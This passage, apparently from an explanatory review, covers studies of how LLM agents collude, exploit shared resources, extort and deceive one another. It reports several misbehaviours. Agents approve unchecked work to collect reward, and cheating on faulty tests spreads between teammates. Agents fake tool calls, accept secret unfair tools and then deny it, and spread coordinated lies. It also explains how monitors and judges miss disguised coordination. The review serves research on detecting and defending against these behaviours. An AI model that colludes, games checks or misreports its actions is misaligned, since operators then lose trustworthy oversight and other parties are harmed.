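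But agents could always follow the rule by rejecting, and their instructions put the rule ahead of the reward. The stronger reply is about the value of the approvals. Luo and colleagues' percentages for the runs in which the log could not be sent convert to the following counts, out of 200 verdicts for each version of the model.

| | Correct work accepted | Correct work rejected | Faulty work accepted | Faulty work rejected |
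|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 124 | 50 | 21 | 5 |
| After training | 10 | 164 | 1 | 25 |

Before training, agents accepted 21 of 26 faulty pieces of work (81%) and 124 of 174 correct ones (71%), so their approval gave an operator no indication of whether the work was sound. If the summaries had let the agents judge quality, as many agents claimed in their reasons, they would have accepted correct work more often than faulty work. An operator who relied on these reviews would have believed that someone had checked the work when nobody had. Approving work unchecked was therefore collusion rather than a sensible shortcut, because the agents collected their reward while whoever relied on the review bore the loss.

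The second row shows that obedience has a drawback too. The trained agents threw out 164 correct pieces of work to stop 25 faulty ones, which few businesses would tolerate for long. Training can keep agents following a badly designed rule, but the operator still has to fix the rule.

The game also lacks a third option, such as passing the work to a person because the evidence is missing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested coding agents that had such an option. One of the tests for their code was wrong, so correct code could not pass them all. The agents were forbidden to cheat by writing code just to satisfy the faulty test, but they could stop and report the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Once a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated as well. Claude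 Opus 5.5, shown an accepted cheat, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Being able to report the problem is therefore enough to keep some models from cheating, while others follow whatever the system appears to approve.

### Evidence from other settings

Cahyono and Luo and colleagues both use Shi and colleagues' game, and some of their findings vary between versions of it. When Cahyono had GPT-6-Luna agents search databases instead of checking code, announcing the end of the reward nearly stopped the collusion, which occurred in only 1 in 25 episodes. He also continued only runs in which collusion had formed within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer might give it up more easily. He tried to repeat the experiment in simulated markets, but new sellers did not start from competitive prices, so he could not tell persistent collusion from mere repetition.

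Cahyono's agents kept a full transcript, whereas many real agents work from summaries. Vaid's results suggest that this difference matters. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% when the notes came from an agent that had not seen the cheat.

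A partner's influence also varies widely. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 420 teams of three agents coding tasks that they could not solve honestly. With a silent teammate, 62.9% of agents cheated. This rose only to 66.2% when the teammate said that it had cheated, and fell to 55.7% when the teammate said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. Peers made a difference only for models whose cheating rate was not already near 0% or 100%. The teammate in this experiment only described what it had done, while Vaid's agents saw working code that the system had marked as accepted. Vaid's setup is closer to the verification game, where the reward itself appears to confirm that breaking the rule was right.

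PROVE has so far been tested on only one model and one kind of rule. The trained agents still followed the rule when Luo and colleagues reworded it or changed the message limit. But the method requires evidence that a program can check, such as whether a log arrived or a test passed, so it would not work where recognising good evidence takes judgement. The evidence must also come through a channel the agents cannot tamper with, because agents in the Hugging Face incident faked tool calls in their own transcripts.

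Agents sometimes do check each other's work. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that could read the submitted code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents in which a trick for passing off false proofs spread through the group, but some agents checked suspicious proofs and raised the alarm. In both cases the reviewers could inspect the work itself, whereas the message limit in Shi and colleagues' game prevented this.

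## How can collusion inside a cooperating team be measured?

Studies of pricing agents measure collusion against the competitive price. In the verification game, an approval without the full log breaks a stated rule. A team that divides up tasks or appointments often has no such benchmark or rule. Its members are supposed to coordinate, so a private agreement between two of them may be harmless, and a poor result may be an honest mistake.

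Researchers can measure collusion by examining what the agents write or what they do, and the two often differ. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) staged 1,000 attempts at collusion among agents running on the open model Qwen3-14B, and 412 succeeded. A monitor that counted attempts would report more than twice as many cases as one that counted successes. Public statements are also a poor guide to actions. In *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), agents wrote a private plan, announced an action and then acted. The same model always took the action it had announced in some games and almost never did in others.

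*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion using agents' messages and actions. It calls collusion "direct" when both favour a subgroup, "attempted" when only the messages do, and "hidden" when only the actions do.

### Regret and coalition advantage

Nakamura and colleagues describe a team's task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. It consists of agents, variables, a domain of permitted values for each variable, and payoff functions that score combinations of values. Each variable belongs to one agent. If x is the full list of choices, the team's objective is the sum of the payoffs:

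F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Suppose assistants A, B and C each book their owner into a workshop on Monday or Tuesday. The variables are the three bookings, each with the domain {Monday, Tuesday}. Each owner gets 2 points for each other owner who attends on the same day. The owners of A and B each get 1 extra point for attending on Tuesday, and C's owner gets 5 extra points for attending on Monday.

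| Bookings | A | B | C | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on Monday | 4 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| All on Tuesday | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| A and B on Tuesday, C on Monday | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

The team does best if everyone comes on Monday. Now suppose A and B privately agree on Tuesday and talk C into joining them. The team's loss is its overall regret:

overall regret = F(best joint choice) − F(actual joint choice) = 17 − 14 = 3

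Overall regret does not show who benefited. For that, Nakamura and colleagues calculate how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice:

agent's regret = best reward available to it, given the others' choices − actual reward

With everyone on Tuesday, A and B could not do better, so their regret is 0. C could have earned 5 by going alone on Monday, so its regret is 5 − 4 = 1. The last step compares the coalition, meaning the agents that coordinate privately, with everyone else:

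coalition advantage = average regret outside the coalition − average regret inside it = 1 − 0 = 1

This measure can miss successful collusion because it calculates each agent's regret with the others' choices held fixed. Suppose C's owner gains only 3 points by coming on Monday. Monday is still best for the team, by 15 points to 14. If everyone moves to Tuesday, A and B still gain a point each and C loses 3. But C would now earn only 3 points by going alone on Monday, so its best reply is to join the others on Tuesday. C's regret is therefore 0, and so is the coalition advantage. Both are 0 at any Nash equilibrium. Overall regret would still show the point the team lost.

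Agents may also care about both the team and the coalition. Nakamura and colleagues represent this with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

agent's objective = (1 − λ) × team's payoff + λ × coalition's payoff

In the first version of the example, A and B together earn 8 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, so they prefer Tuesday once λ exceeds 0.6. The researchers use λ to describe how strongly a prompt pushes the agents towards collusion, and the agents never calculate it themselves.

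### A private channel between two agents

Nakamura and colleagues built tests in which agents allocated software tickets, scheduled hospital patients or arranged meetings. The agents discussed the task for several rounds before each made its choices. In the main experiment, on 19 models, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting a use for it. They compared the results with runs on the same problems without the channel. In a separate condition, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

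| Models in which | Pair not told to collude | Pair told to maximise its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Judge's rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that an unprompted channel mainly produces attempted collusion, and their statistical test supports this. Across all models, the judge's rating clearly rose, by 0.51 on average, while the average rise in coalition advantage was indistinguishable from zero (0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19). They initially interpret the left-hand column as hidden collusion because more models showed collusion in actions than in messages. But coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, which is close to the half expected by chance if the channel had no effect.

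The evidence for collusive actions is stronger for GPT-4.1-mini. Over 50 problems, the channel raised the coalition advantage of its agents by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). However, Nakamura and colleagues chose this model for the longer test because it had shown a large effect in the shorter one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites an 18.5% gain in coalition advantage from an earlier version of the study with six models. The larger test does not clearly confirm that gain.

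Even the increase in collusive talk has an innocent explanation. In one message that Nakamura and colleagues print, an agent tells its partner which task it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates, as a good teammate would. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

### Plans that agents did not carry out

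Agents running on Kimi-K2 planned to collude when told to, but often chose actions that did not help their coalition. Other agents might have taken the tasks they wanted, so Nakamura and colleagues let the colluders choose first. This brought no significant improvement, because the colluders still passed up better choices. Harsher prompts that urged the agents to deceive and manipulate the others did not solve the problem either, and a plain request to maximise the coalition's reward raised its advantage more.

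The agents' messages revealed a willingness to collude that their actions did not, but judging by the messages alone would have overestimated the damage they did. A more capable model might carry out the same plans, although larger models in the study tended to show less collusion in their actions than smaller ones when nobody had told them to collude.

### Position, persuasion and network shape

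In the hospital test, coalitions usually gained an advantage if they included the agent that distributed scarce supplies among the hospitals. Overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for honest teams, so an operator who watched only the total result would not have noticed the collusion. When Nakamura and colleagues told these coalitions to do damage even if doing so harmed them too, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer ways to influence the outcome and achieved their aims less reliably.

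Colluding agents can also talk others into making worse choices. Nakamura and colleagues tried three tactics in the ticket test: presenting a poor choice as helpful, claiming authority, and offering a favour in return. They used three models and three communication networks: a star, where all messages pass through one central agent; a complete network, where every agent can reach every other; and a random network, where the links are set by chance. The table shows in how many of the three models each tactic lowered the coalition's average regret.

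| Tactic | Star | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading help | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claimed authority | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Traded favours | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Persuasion helped colluders in seven of nine cases on the star network, but in only three of nine on each of the other networks. Misleading help and claimed authority worked in the same number of cases, though Nakamura and colleagues call misleading help the most consistent tactic. Misleading help was less risky, raising the coalition's regret by about 40% at worst, while each of the other tactics more than doubled it in some cases. The other tactics backfired when both colluders went after the same task and incurred a penalty for duplicating work. Each average covers only five runs with widely varying results, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

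The star had a different effect in the meeting test, where colluders falsely claimed that colleagues were away all week. When each colluder lied about a different colleague, belief in the lies often stayed low on both the star and the complete network, because honest agents could check a claim through nearby agents. When all the colluders repeated the same lie, belief in it grew roughly in line with the number of colluders on most networks. The team's schedule suffered less than the level of belief might suggest, so the number of agents that believe a lie is also a poor measure of harm.

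Two countermeasures worked in small trials. In the ticket test, a monitor read the private channel and publicly reported any agreement about who would take which task. This cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42, but the monitor would also expose harmless coordination. In the meeting test, showing agents a reliable record of a colleague's availability cut acceptance of the false claim from 8 of 40 cases to none.

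### Offering agents an unfair tool

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let agents decide whether to have a private channel. Giving two agents a channel would not show whether they would have sought one. The agents competed in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim what they are, and only the next player may challenge the claim. A player who is caught bluffing or who challenges an honest claim risks elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if the river becomes too polluted, and can freeze a neighbour for five steps.

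One player was offered a secret tool, either a private channel or a set of strategic hints, to share with a partner of its choice. The tool worked only if the partner also agreed. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. A model that refuses can also block other models' alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but it chose Claude as its partner so often that only 30% of its channel offers and 3% of its hint offers led to an alliance.

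Both models that had refused the tools began accepting them when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness or fighting the other players. Four newer models also accepted the neutral offers more often, except where they already accepted every offer described as unfair.

| Share of offers accepted | Channel, "unfair" | Hints, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hints, neutral |
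|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

An explicit ethical warning reduced acceptance the most. Among the original 12 models, it cut the rate to 16% or less in all eight larger ones, but three of the four small ones still accepted at least 55% of the time. A warning that also threatened penalties lowered those three models' rates to between 33% and 65%. Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of hints from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel, and the eight open models did not change their answers. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even if the evaluator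 could not see its decision. Zeng and Rudzicz point out that someone supplying a harmful tool has no reason to add a warning.

Accepting a neutral offer may not count as willingness to collude, because the agent has not been told that the tool is unfair, and alliances are normal in many games. Zeng and Rudzicz reply that the tool gives two players an advantage over others who never agreed to it and cannot detect it. Their argument is stronger for the offers that tell the agent this. The standard offer also presents the tool as coming from the game's designer, which an agent could take as permission, but most models gave the same answer when the researchers removed that detail.

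Agents' own reports are unreliable evidence of what they accepted. When a questioner could see only the agent's answer, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied having accepted a secret tool. It usually denied accepting fair tools too, so its denials are not specific to collusion. The two GPT models sometimes denied accepting secret tools but never fair ones. Claude Opus 5 never denied anything it had accepted.

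Zeng and Rudzicz also let four small open models keep playing with the tools. In Liar's Bar, partners used the channel to reveal their cards and promise not to challenge each other. Their challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. The other players' scores did not change significantly. In Cleanup, the channel lowered the other players' average score from 5.5 to 0.3, while the partners' score did not change significantly. Each before-and-after comparison therefore clearly shows only half of collusion, either the partners' gain (Liar's Bar) or the other players' loss (Cleanup). As evidence that the partners gained in Cleanup, Zeng and Rudzicz compare total scores with those from runs without a tool. Each condition had only three runs.

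### Unreliable judges and ordinary errors

Nakamura and colleagues checked their judge against three people who rated 36 conversations. The judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the people's median ratings on whether collusion had occurred. The correlations were lower, at 0.37 and 0.42, for two questions about attempts to influence other agents, and the people also agreed less with each other on those questions. The judge did not differ significantly from an individual human rater, but 36 conversations are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

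A judge's accuracy also depends on what it knows in advance. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tested judges on records of card games, 20 with collusion and 20 without. A Qwen3-32B judge caught one of the 20 collusive games. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 games when it had no description of the behaviour. After receiving one, it caught 19 of the collusive games and wrongly flagged nine of the others. It made no mistakes once it also had examples, but an operator looking for a new kind of collusion would have no examples to provide. Agents can also disguise their coordination as ordinary conversation, which makes a judge's task harder.

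Measuring actions avoids these problems but requires information that operators often lack. Nakamura and colleagues knew the best joint outcome, each agent's reward and which agents belonged to the coalition. Their tasks also ended after a single set of choices, so coalition members could not repay favours later.

Regret also cannot distinguish collusion from a mistake. In the workshop example, C's regret would be the same if C had misread its calendar. Repeated comparisons with a control group can help, but they need many runs. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared multi-agent set-ups that should have performed equally well. One batch of runs showed a gap of 18 percentage points, but a second batch did not reproduce it.

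Outside the laboratory, there may be no control group. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models began writing to a small German-language wiki. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analysed the wiki's public logs by looking for pages that several agents had edited at around the same time. In the first analysis, the agents appeared to coordinate to a degree that chance would produce only about once in 2,000 tries. The paper then demonstrates four pitfalls of this kind of analysis on the same logs. Agents working on similar tasks may edit the same page because they need the same information, so a pattern that chance cannot explain is not proof of collusion.

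## When do agents exploit one another or a shared resource?

Collusion requires at least two agents, but a single agent can take value from others on its own. It can overuse a shared resource, demand a lot in return for cooperating, bargain better than its partner or spread false information.

### A shared stock that can run out

Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 units of fish. After each round's harvest, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10, then 50 remain and the stock returns to 100, so the agents can keep doing this forever.

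If one agent takes 30 while the others take 10 each, 30 remain and regrow to 60. Repeating the same harvest of 70 would empty the lake. Going back to 10 each would still shrink the stock to 20 by the following round. To restore it, the agents have to fish less than before. For example, not fishing for one round would bring the stock from 60 back to 100.

An agent can take at most the 60 that the others leave, and doing so ends the fishing. Taking 10 a round forever is worth 10 / (1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, so restraint is better than taking all 60 if δ is above 5/6, or about 0.83. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to hold back if it is patient and expects the others to do the same. If it expects them to empty the lake, it should take what it can now. The agents that flooded a shared job queue with requests similarly overused a common resource.

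A shared resource that has collapsed does not recover, whereas sellers in the pricing game can return to a high price after a price war.

### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turned this commons into GovSim, a test for language models. Five agents running on the same model choose their catches privately each month, see what everyone took and then discuss it. A run lasts up to 12 months, and the stock collapses permanently if it falls below 5. The paper also presents the same arithmetic as a shared pasture and a polluted river.

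GPT-4o did best, sustaining the shared resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. Most of the smaller models exhausted it in the first month or two.

Much of this overuse came from poor reasoning rather than greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch without any group discussion, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also sustained the resource for longer in GovSim. In another experiment, they added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated limit. Runs then lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues credit "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the limit, which they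 would otherwise have had to work out, and this may have helped as much as the moral reasoning.

Discussion helped too. Among the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22% when the agents could not talk.

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a cooperative group could cope with a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing before a fifth joined. The fifth was instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average total catch per agent fell from 66 to 35. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, and the others then persuaded it to take less.

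These are old models, and some newer ones manage the resource easily when every agent tries to cooperate. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

### One defector among four

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses GovSim to measure how much damage one agent can do on purpose. It distinguishes six uncooperative behaviours, each based on an idea from game theory or social science.

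| Behaviour | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its fair share, often while sounding cooperative |
| Strategic deception | Makes promises that it plans to break |
| Threat | Demands a large share and threatens harm if anyone objects |
| Punishment | Harms agents that break rules or compete with it, even at a cost to itself |
| First-mover advantage | Acts early so that the others have to accept what is left |
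| Panic buying | Overuses the resource for fear that others will do so first |

To simulate a behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans, each setting out how much to catch and what message to send in each of the 12 rounds. It discarded any plan that broke the rules of the game or did not match the behaviour. It then scored the rest on how well they fitted the behaviour, how much the agent would gain, how hard the plan would be to detect and how persuasive its messages were. One of four agents received the best plan as its instructions, and Claude revised the remaining steps after each round. Human raters found the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 runs.

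The table shows how many rounds the resource lasted, averaged over the six behaviours, and the share of harvests that exceeded the sustainable limit.

| Model | Rounds, all cooperative | Rounds, one defector | Overuse, all cooperative | Overuse, one defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
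| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that groups of cooperative agents are perfectly stable and that a defector makes them collapse. This was true of groups running on the two GPT models, but groups running on the other four models were already failing without a defector.

The defector probably reduced its own catch as well. With GPT-5-mini, the average catch per agent fell from 120 to 55, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same, rose from 0 to 0.2. If the other three agents caught equal amounts, these averages imply that the defector caught about 99 and each of the others about 40. The defector would have caught 120 by cooperating. For GPT-4.1-mini, the same calculation gives a catch of about 105 for the defector.

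Greedy and first-mover agents destroyed the resource fastest. One greedy plan was to take 25 units every round. If the other three agents kept taking 10 each, the stock would shrink from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30, and run out in the fourth round. Deceivers took longer to cause a collapse, and punishers did the least damage because they waited for someone else to break a rule.

The punishment could still destroy the resource it was meant to protect. In one plan, the agent warned that if anyone ever took more than 8 units, it would take 40 in every later round. Four agents can sustainably take 12.5 each, so a harmless catch of 9 would have set off the collapse. This is the grim trigger from the pricing game, but here the punishment itself depletes the shared resource. A fine set by an institution would punish the agent without reducing the fish stock.

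### One agent with more power

The agents in GovSim all have the same powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one agent in a group of four an advantage. The "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same catch limit as they do. The "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In a further version, only the king sees the true size of the stock and can announce a false figure to the others.

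The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs for each entry.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who reports the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Borah's game, a selfish king has little reason to empty the pool before the last round. A full pool holds $120, and what remains after each round's harvest doubles, up to that limit. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of whatever the group leaves. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each from a full pool, leaving $75. A king who takes all of it earns 75/3 = $25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns 15/3 + 60/4 = $20, and the remaining $60 doubles to refill the pool for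 the next round.

In the runs Borah examined where the pool survived, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little at first and a large share in the final round. GPT-5 groups lasted only 3.8 rounds on average with a king, but kept the pool going in every run with a boss. Limiting what the most powerful agent could take protected both the group and that agent from the agent's own bad judgement.

Survival fell further for GPT-4o and o3 when the king could misreport the stock, but only by two runs for one model and one run for the other.

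### Extortion in a repeated game

In a two-agent game, one agent can exploit the other by cooperating just enough to make resistance unprofitable. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes Press and Dyson's 2012 discovery that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can impose a linear relationship between both players' average payoffs. They called these strategies "zero-determinant" after the algebra in their proof.

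In the earlier two-shop game, each shop earns 1 if both charge low, and a shop's surplus is whatever it earns above 1. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) gives a strategy that makes agent A's surplus three times agent B's. Under this strategy, A chooses each day's price at random, with odds that depend only on the previous day's prices.

| Yesterday's prices (A, B) | A's surplus | B's surplus | A's surplus − 3 × B's | Chance that A charges high today |
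|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| High, low | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Low, high | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| Low, low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that such strategies work. Count a high price from A as 1 and a low price as 0. Each figure in the last column then differs from A's price yesterday by 1/26 of the figure in the fourth column. Over a long game these differences must average zero, because the share of days on which A charges high cannot rise or fall forever. The fourth column must therefore average zero too, which means that A's average surplus is three times B's, whatever B does.

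B can influence only how much there is to share.

| How often B charges high | A's average profit | B's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the days, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

B earns the most by always charging high, so an agent that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own profit will learn to give in. A, the extortioner, then earns more than the 3 it would earn if both cooperated, as *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) points out. But B can also refuse by charging low every day, which costs B 0.91 a day and A 2.73, so B has the stronger bargaining position if it can hold out.

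People sometimes resist extortion. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people cooperated only half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, so the generous programs earned more. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a newer experiment in which people played for longer and knew that their opponent was a computer. They eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up earning more than they would have from mutual cooperation. People may be less inclined to punish unfairness when no person gains from it, which would make AI agents effective extortioners.

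### Why extortion rarely spreads

Extortioners do worse as they become more common, because they meet each other more often. When two agents each insist on three times the other's surplus, neither can get any, so each earns 1. An agent that always charges a high price earns 1.91 against an extortioner, so such agents can spread among extortioners.

Tit-for-tat, which starts with a high price and then copies its rival's last one, can also resist extortion. Tit-for-tat and an extortioner each earn only 1 when they meet, but two tit-for-tat agents earn 3 each, so a population of extortioners is not evolutionarily stable. *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Young, 2017) also found tit-for-tat to be an efficient defence against extortion when the players move in turn.

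In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, selection did not favour extortion in populations of more than about ten players. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) found that selection replaces extortioners with generous strategies, which accept a larger share of the loss when players do not fully cooperate.

Extortion can succeed in very small populations, where an agent can spread by earning more than its rivals even if everyone earns little. Adami and Hintze found that zero-determinant strategies can be stable if the players that use them recognise each other, because they can then exploit outsiders without exploiting each other (*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, 2012). Extortion can also last between two separate populations, where extortioners do not meet their own kind. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts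 living in them, and found that when the symbionts adapted faster, the hosts came to take more than 90% of the surplus because the symbionts adjusted to them.

The last two exceptions could matter for AI agents, because copies of one model might recognise each other, and a large company could keep its sales agent's strategy fixed while its customers' agents adapt to it. But these studies used simple strategies, so they do not show whether language-model agents would extort others or give in to extortion.

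### Stronger and weaker negotiators

An agent can take a larger share without threatening anyone if it is better at bargaining. Anthropic ran its employee marketplace four times in parallel. The stronger Opus model represented everyone in two runs, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku. When selling the same lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

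Opus also saved buyers $2.45 per item on average, nearly as much as it gained for sellers. If the two effects can be added together, a strong seller facing a weak buyer gets about $5 more than a weak seller facing a strong buyer. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. However, the agents chose which deals to pursue, and Anthropic notes that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

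Participants rated the deals about equally fair, and they did not reliably prefer the results they got from the stronger agent. Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs without saying which model had represented them, and asked them to rank the runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. Nobody lost real money through Haiku, because Anthropic carried out only the deals from one of the all-Opus runs.

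### One lying source among four

Agents also depend on each other for information, and a dishonest agent can exploit this. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic describes a test in which an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

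Anthropic compared the agents with two simple policies, one that averages all the reports and one that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the second policy. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62.

How much the agents' information overlaps matters as much as which model they use. In Borah's game, the king was the only source on the size of the stock, so the other agents had nothing to check its figure against. In the meeting test described earlier, agents with access to a reliable record believed none of the false claims.

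### Protecting weaker agents

Making agents more suspicious would help against liars, but could lead them to dismiss an honest agent that knows something the others do not. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the better one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Anthropic argues that human societies handle this problem with institutions such as reputation, courts and peer review, which agents do not yet have.

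Monitoring offers partial protection. In the 2026 version of their study, Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that defences based on language models detected some uncooperative behaviours but largely missed others.

Telling a weaker agent to bargain harder may not help much. In Anthropic's marketplace, sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. Anthropic acknowledges that this conflicts with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

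A more direct remedy would be to tell people that the other side has a stronger agent, so they could upgrade their own or refuse to trade. Anthropic did not test this because it kept the models secret until after the survey. Its lying scout may also have been easier to catch than a real deceiver, which could tell the truth until the other agents trusted it and then lie only about the most important decision, leaving no earlier contradictions to expose it.

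## Why do groups of similar agents fail together, and how do their conflicts end?

In Anthropic's test with four scouts, an agent could catch the lying scout because the honest scouts did not repeat its errors. Running agents on the same model is one source of correlated failure, because they often make the same errors, and a second opinion may then only repeat the first.

### How correlation changes the odds

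Suppose a firm gives every task to 30 agents, and each agent gets 1% of tasks wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly 15 agents get the same task wrong is

C(30, 15) × 0.01¹⁵ × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²²

Here C(30, 15), about 155 million, is the number of ways to choose 15 agents from 30. Sixteen or more errors are far less likely, so the chance that at least half the agents err is also around 10⁻²². If the agents always err together, that chance is 1%.

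Even a small shared weakness removes most of the protection that comes from using many agents. For example, a flaw in the common model might make all 30 agents fail on 0.1% of tasks, while each agent errs independently on 0.9% of the rest.

| | Independent errors | Small shared flaw | Always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors per task | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that at least half err | about 10⁻²² | 0.1% | 1% |
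| Chance that none err | 74% | 76% | 99% |

An operator who tracks only the average error rate would see no difference between the three cases. Correlation even helps if a job needs every agent to succeed. It is harmful when the operator relies on redundancy, for example by having several agents review the same work or vote on an answer.

Different language models make many of the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 99.6% of the time. Some of the overlap in errors comes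 from the questions, since a tempting wrong option could mislead people too.

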